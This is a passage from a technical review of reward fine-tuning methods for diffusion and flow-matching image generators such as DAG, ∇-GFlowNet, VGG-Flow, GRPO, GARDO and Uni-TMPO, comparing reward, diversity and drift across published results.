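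In the pretrained rows, FID compares the pretrained model with itself, yet it is 216 on one set of prompts and 563 on the other, because 64 images are far too few to estimate the features' covariance.

On the aesthetic reward, DAG-DB, which is meant to preserve diversity, lost more than half of the original diversity, while DDPO lost about 8%. But DAG-DB also gained 1.90 points of reward, against 0.85 for DDPO. The final scores aren't enough to tell which method loses less diversity for the same gain. DAG-DB must have passed DDPO's final reward of about 6.68 on its way to 7.73, and its diversity at that point could have been higher or lower than DDPO's. The scores also don't show how much diversity DDPO would have kept if it had trained until it reached 7.73.

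The trade-off plots in the same paper have the kind of data needed to rank DAG-DB against DDPO at equal reward, with a point for each checkpoint, saved every five updates. Liu and colleagues didn't make that comparison. They used the plots to argue that their new method improved on the baselines in reward, diversity and closeness to the pretrained model.

The results for HPSv2 come closer to such a ranking, because DDPO and DAG-DB both finished at 0.252. The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 gives DDPO's diversity as 3.49, which is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. At 3.49, DDPO would have been less diverse than every other method in the table, including one that had collapsed to 19.0, while also staying closest to the pretrained model. If the correct value is 34.9, DDPO was about 7% more diverse than DAG-DB at the same reward. The 2024 paper's exception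 on HPSv2 also favors DDPO by a similar margin, although the two papers measured diversity differently. Both methods raised the reward by only 0.014, so this comparison provides little evidence about what happens after longer training.

The ImageReward results contain a second apparent misprint. The column heading gives all the rewards in tenths, so DAG-DB's printed 4.70 would mean 0.47. But the printed values for two methods that train directly on the reward's gradient are 1.36 and 1.59. These appear to be in whole units, because in tenths they would put both methods far below DAG-DB, which they easily beat on the other two rewards. DDPO's printed 0.27 could be in either unit, and DAG-DB's reward is higher in both cases. DAG-DB's diversity is 26.8 and DDPO's is 38.5, but the rewards are again too far apart to draw a conclusion about diversity.

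In the second round of tests, DAG-DB's lead over DDPO on the aesthetic reward also narrowed, from 1.34 points to 1.05. DAG-DB's score rose from 7.66 to 7.73, and DDPO's rose from 6.32 to 6.68. The two papers used different samplers and different rules for choosing a checkpoint, so the smaller gap may not mean that the original baseline was weak.

### The missing comparison with a KL penalty

Neither paper compared the diversity of DAG and KL-penalized reinforcement learning at equal reward. DPOK has a KL penalty, but Zhang and colleagues reported only its aesthetic score. The penalty lowers the reward somewhat by design, so a weaker one would probably have allowed a higher score. Liu and colleagues included no reinforcement learning baseline with a penalty tied to the pretrained model.

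A fair test would train DPOK with several KL penalty strengths and DAG with several values of β, then compare diversity within each prompt at matching rewards. DDPO is a weak baseline for diversity because its objective ignores it, whereas a KL penalty helps preserve the pretrained model's variety without a flow network. DAG could produce more diverse images than DDPO at every reward level and still do no better than DPOK.

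## December 2024 to 2026: putting the pretrained model into the target

In the December 2024 paper that remeasured DAG, Liu and colleagues warned that a model trained on reward alone may over-optimize it and lose its ability to produce natural-looking images. Their method, ∇-GFlowNet, aims for the prior-tilted target that Zhang and colleagues had suggested in a remark. Besides an image's score, it uses the score's gradient (the ∇, or "nabla", in the name), which is the direction in which the image would have to change to score higher.

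### From detailed balance to gradients

The derivation starts from the logarithm of detailed balance:

log F(x_t) + log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = log F(x_{t−1}) + log q(x_t | x_{t−1})

Take the gradient of both sides with respect to the cleaner image, x_{t−1}. The first term drops out because it depends only on x_t:

∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = ∇ log F(x_{t−1}) + ∇ log q(x_t | x_{t−1})

The pretrained model obeys the same equation with its own flow, F_pre, provided it has learned to reverse the noising process exactly. Both models share the noising process q, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

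∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − ∇ log p_pretrained(x_{t−1} | x_t) = ∇ log [ F(x_{t−1}) / F_pre(x_{t−1}) ]

At the finished image, the ratio of flows is proportional to R(x_0)^β, so the right-hand side is β∇r(x_0). The fine-tuned and pretrained denoising steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so the left-hand side is the difference between their means divided by that variance. Fine-tuning should therefore shift the mean of each step from its pretrained value in the direction that raises the flow ratio.

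Nobody knows this ratio for a noisy image, so Liu and colleagues estimate its gradient with the same forward-looking idea as DAG:

∇ log [ F(x_t) / F_pre(x_t) ] ≈ β γ_t ∇r(x̂_θ(x_t)) + g_φ(x_t)

The first term is the reward gradient at the model's guess of the clean image. The factor γ_t equals α_t² in the noising formula. It is close to 0 when x_t is mostly noise and the guess is poor, and it reaches 1 at the finished image. The network g_φ learns the remaining error. The main loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the subtracted equation, and a second loss comes from taking gradients with respect to x_t instead. A model that brings both losses to zero, with the right gradient at x_0, samples from the prior-tilted target.

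DAG's balance gap is a single number that shows only whether a step was too likely or too unlikely. A gradient has a separate entry for each of the 16,384 numbers in the compressed image. ∇-GFlowNet uses the reward's gradient, so the reward must be differentiable. Unlike DDPO and DAG, it can't train on the size of a compressed file.

Dividing the two balance equations without taking gradients gives a loss that still works with any scorer, residual detailed balance (residual DB):

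F_r(x_t) p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = F_r(x_{t−1}) p_pretrained(x_{t−1} | x_t), with F_r = F / F_pre

Multiplying the residual detailed balance (DB) condition over every step of a path gives relative trajectory balance. Residual DB is a useful baseline because it has the same target as ∇-GFlowNet but doesn't use the reward's gradient.

### Results after 200 updates

The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the aesthetic reward. One baseline, DRaFT-1, simply maximizes the reward by passing its gradient back through the last denoising step.

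| Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity (×100) | FID from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| Residual DB | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1065 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1665 |

DRaFT-1 gained far more reward than ∇-GFlowNet but lost nearly all its diversity. Their rewards differ too much for a good comparison of diversity at the end of training, though Liu and colleagues also report a better trade-off between reward and diversity for ∇-GFlowNet across checkpoints. DAG-DB is a closer match because its final reward, 7.73, was nearly the same as ∇-GFlowNet's, and it had about half the diversity.

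The table shows that Residual DB drifted further from the pretrained model on average than DAG-DB, which is surprising because Residual DB's target includes that model and DAG-DB's doesn't. Including the pretrained model in the target was evidently not enough to keep the fine-tuned model close to it. Residual DB's FID also varied greatly between the three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 587. The reward gradient probably explains much of ∇-GFlowNet's advantage, but the two methods also used different learning rates and different penalties on rapid change.

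The advantage over direct maximization was smaller on HPSv2. ∇-GFlowNet reached 0.353, and its diversity fell by about a third from the original, from 37.8 to 24.4. DRaFT-1 reached 0.370 with a diversity of 19.0.

### How strong is the prior?

Liu and colleagues compared β values of 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 on the aesthetic reward. A higher β raised the reward faster but reduced diversity and moved the model further from the pretrained one.

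All three values are much larger than DAG's 100. Liu and colleagues chose the range so that the reward gradients would outweigh the pretrained model's gradients. In the earlier four-image example, the pretrained model lowered the junk image's odds by a factor of 3,000. At a β of 5,000, that factor would cancel a reward error of only 0.0016, so a model that reached the target would behave almost as if it were only maximizing reward.

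The diversity in the results must therefore come in large part from stopping training well short of the target. Training lasted only 200 updates, a penalty kept each update from changing the model's predictions too much, and γ_t weakened the reward gradient at noisy steps. When Liu and colleagues removed that weakening, the reward rose faster and diversity fell.

They also tried a weaker prior by raising the pretrained distribution to a power η below 1, which improved the trade-off between reward and diversity. This contradicts the idea that a stronger prior always preserves more diversity at a given reward. It doesn't show that the prior is useless, because a power below 1 flattens the distribution, which could add variety by itself.

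Falling short of the target can also hurt diversity, as Zhang found in related work on prompts. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to rewrite prompts, using a prior-tilted target and a GFlowNet loss. The plain version still collapsed to similar prompts, while a growing share of neurons in the flow model became inactive. To counter this, they periodically reset the flow function's last layer, replayed high-reward prompts more often, and gave the model a learning signal at every word fragment.

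### VGG-Flow and Stable Diffusion 3

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching. They turn noise into an image by following a velocity field v, which gives the direction and speed of change at every moment. Only the starting noise is random, so the steps after it lack the probability densities that detailed balance requires.

One solution is to add randomness back in a way that leaves the distribution of images unchanged. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, instead replaced GFlowNets with optimal control, the theory of steering a system at the lowest cost. Their method, VGG-Flow, minimizes the average over starting noises of

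(λ/2) ∫ ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v_pretrained(x_t, t)‖² dt − r(x_0)

Departing from the pretrained velocity costs something, and a high final reward pays for it. If V(x, t) is the lowest cost still to come from image x at time t, the best velocity is

v_θ = v_pretrained − (1/λ) ∇V(x, t)

VGG-Flow estimates −∇V much as ∇-GFlowNet estimates its flow ratio, by adding a learned correction to the reward gradient at the predicted finished image. Its objective weighs reward against effort separately for each starting noise, so training no longer guarantees that the model samples from the prior-tilted distribution.

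After 400 updates on the aesthetic reward, VGG-Flow had raised the score from 5.99 to 8.24, while diversity slipped only from 23.1 to 22.1. ReFL, which directly increases the reward of a guess made late in denoising, reached 10.00 with a diversity of 5.6. The other two rewards allow a fairer comparison, because VGG-Flow and ReFL finished practically level:

| Reward used for training | VGG-Flow reward | ReFL reward | VGG-Flow diversity | ReFL diversity |
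|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.386 | 0.387 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| PickScore, learned from human choices | 23.21 | 23.19 | 20.9 | 17.7 |

VGG-Flow produced clearly more diverse images than the baselines at equal reward. But the baselines all used the reward's gradient, so the results don't show how VGG-Flow compares with DAG or KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

### Tests by other groups

An outside group, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), made the comparison with a KL penalty that was missing in 2024. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduced a method called DRIFT and used ∇-GFlowNet as a baseline. It also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind Flow-GRPO, with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The table gives the reward, rescaled to 0–1, followed by DreamSim diversity.

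| Model and training reward | Pretrained | GRPO with KL penalty | ∇-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.27 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.17 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.23 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.73 / 0.40 |

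∇-GFlowNet had a small advantage on the older model with HPSv2. On the newer model, GRPO achieved higher reward at the same diversity. In theory, the two methods should perform about equally, because both train toward a target distribution weighted by the pretrained model. GRPO also doesn't need a differentiable reward.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, ∇-GFlowNet kept 56% of the pretrained model's diversity and DDPO kept 53%, at a slightly higher reward of 0.59. In the 2024 aesthetic test, the figures had been 83% and 92%. The two tests used different rewards and training settings, so the results don't conflict, but the high diversity in the earlier test doesn't carry over to every setting.

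Liu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty fails to stop the decline because these methods train on images from the current model, so the penalty acts only on what that model still produces. Once the model stops producing a certain kind of image, no samples of that kind remain in training, and the penalty can't restore it. The same argument applies to ∇-GFlowNet, which also learns from its own recent images.

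DRIFT adds a direct bonus for differences between images generated from the same prompt. In the PickScore test, it scored 0.92 on reward and 0.57 on DreamSim diversity. Its training also used DreamSim, so other diversity measures are more informative. On the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images, DRIFT scored 44.9 and ∇-GFlowNet 44.2, so DRIFT's main advantage in this test was a much higher reward at similar diversity.

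Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Score Matching* that ∇-GFlowNet, VGG-Flow, DDPO and several other methods can share one form of loss. Each method trains the model towards the pretrained model's prediction plus an estimate of the direction that increases expected reward. DDPO gets its estimate by multiplying the final reward by the random noise added at a step. This estimate is correct on average but has very high variance. ∇-GFlowNet uses the reward gradient at a guess of the clean image, which has much lower variance but is biased when the image is still mostly noise.

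The learned correction g_φ is supposed to remove that bias. Lee and colleagues measured the correction in ∇-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow and found it negligible beside the reward gradient throughout generation. They attribute this to weak supervision, because the main direct constraint on the network is that it output zero at the finished image. Removing the correction saved time and left the trade-offs about the same. The full VGG-Flow did slightly better in one comparison of reward against drift, but it used roughly twice the memory. The second loss in ∇-GFlowNet was also unnecessary, and it destabilized training when weighted heavily.

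The proof that ∇-GFlowNet samples from the prior-tilted target requires a working correction. Without one, the bias stays in the model. The bias did the most damage when the reward depended on what the picture contains, because the noisy early steps determine the composition. Lee and colleagues switched to reward gradients at finished images and gave the early steps more weight, and the reward rose substantially faster.

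### Does a prior prevent reward hacking?

In *GARDO* (2025), He, Ye and colleagues pointed out that when the pretrained model assigns two images equal probability, the prior does not correct a reward that is wrongly higher for the worse one.

They tested the prior's protection by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic check of whether objects, counts, colours and positions match the prompt. They then scored the images with HPSv3, a predictor of human preference that they had not used in training.

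| Model after 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without the penalty, GenEval rose while HPSv3 and diversity fell sharply, a clear case of reward hacking. The penalty kept HPSv3 and diversity near or above their original levels, but the model learned less of the task. The prior therefore helped in practice, though part of the benefit may come from slower progress, since an unpenalized run stopped at a GenEval score of 0.81 might also have looked better.

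GARDO gets most of the protection without that drawback. It compares each image's rank within its batch under the training reward with its rank under two other scorers. It then applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks suspiciously high by comparison. GARDO also gives extra credit to good images that differ from their nearest neighbour, which raised diversity above the pretrained model's.

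To let learning continue, GARDO periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. This gives up the fixed prior. Suppose the penalty applied to every image and training reached its optimum before each replacement. After k rounds the distribution would be

p(x) ∝ p_pretrained(x) exp(k β r(x))

so the reward would count k times as much as in a single round. Protection then depends more and more on the other scorers, and on their not sharing the training reward's mistakes.

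### Matching rewards within a group

A method from September 2026 returns to sampling by reward. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, generate a group of images for one prompt, 27 in the main setting, and turn their standardized rewards r̃_i into target shares:

q_i = exp(β r̃_i) / Σ_j exp(β r̃_j)

Training adjusts the relative probabilities of the 27 denoising paths to match these shares. The method, Uni-TMPO, needs no flow network because the unknown total cancels within the group. As in DAG, the shares depend only on reward, and any penalty for moving away from the pretrained model is added separately. Uni-TMPO can redistribute probability only among images the model has already produced.

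Ma and colleagues tested DAG-DB as a baseline on FLUX.1-dev, a much newer model than the one Zhang and colleagues had used. Ma's group measured diversity in several ways, including LGMD, which is higher when there are fewer near-duplicates.

| Training reward | Method | Reward | LGMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Pretrained | 0.647 | −0.031 |
| GenEval | DAG-DB | 0.889 | 0.097 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.946 | −0.089 |
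| GenEval | Uni-TMPO | 0.954 | 0.136 |
| PickScore | Pretrained | 22.60 | −0.056 |
| PickScore | DAG-DB | 23.69 | 0.139 |
| PickScore | TreeGRPO | 23.67 | −0.281 |
| PickScore | Uni-TMPO | 24.30 | 0.199 |

In the PickScore rows, DAG-DB and TreeGRPO, a version of GRPO whose denoising paths branch like a tree, earned almost the same reward, but DAG-DB's images were far more diverse. Comparisons at nearly equal reward are rare, and this one is good independent evidence for DAG's original claim against reward maximization. DAG-DB was the slowest method, however, taking 187.5 seconds per iteration on GenEval against 91.9 for Uni-TMPO. Its images also lost some quality by other measures. After training on GenEval, their PickScore fell from 22.30 to 22.00, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 22.11.
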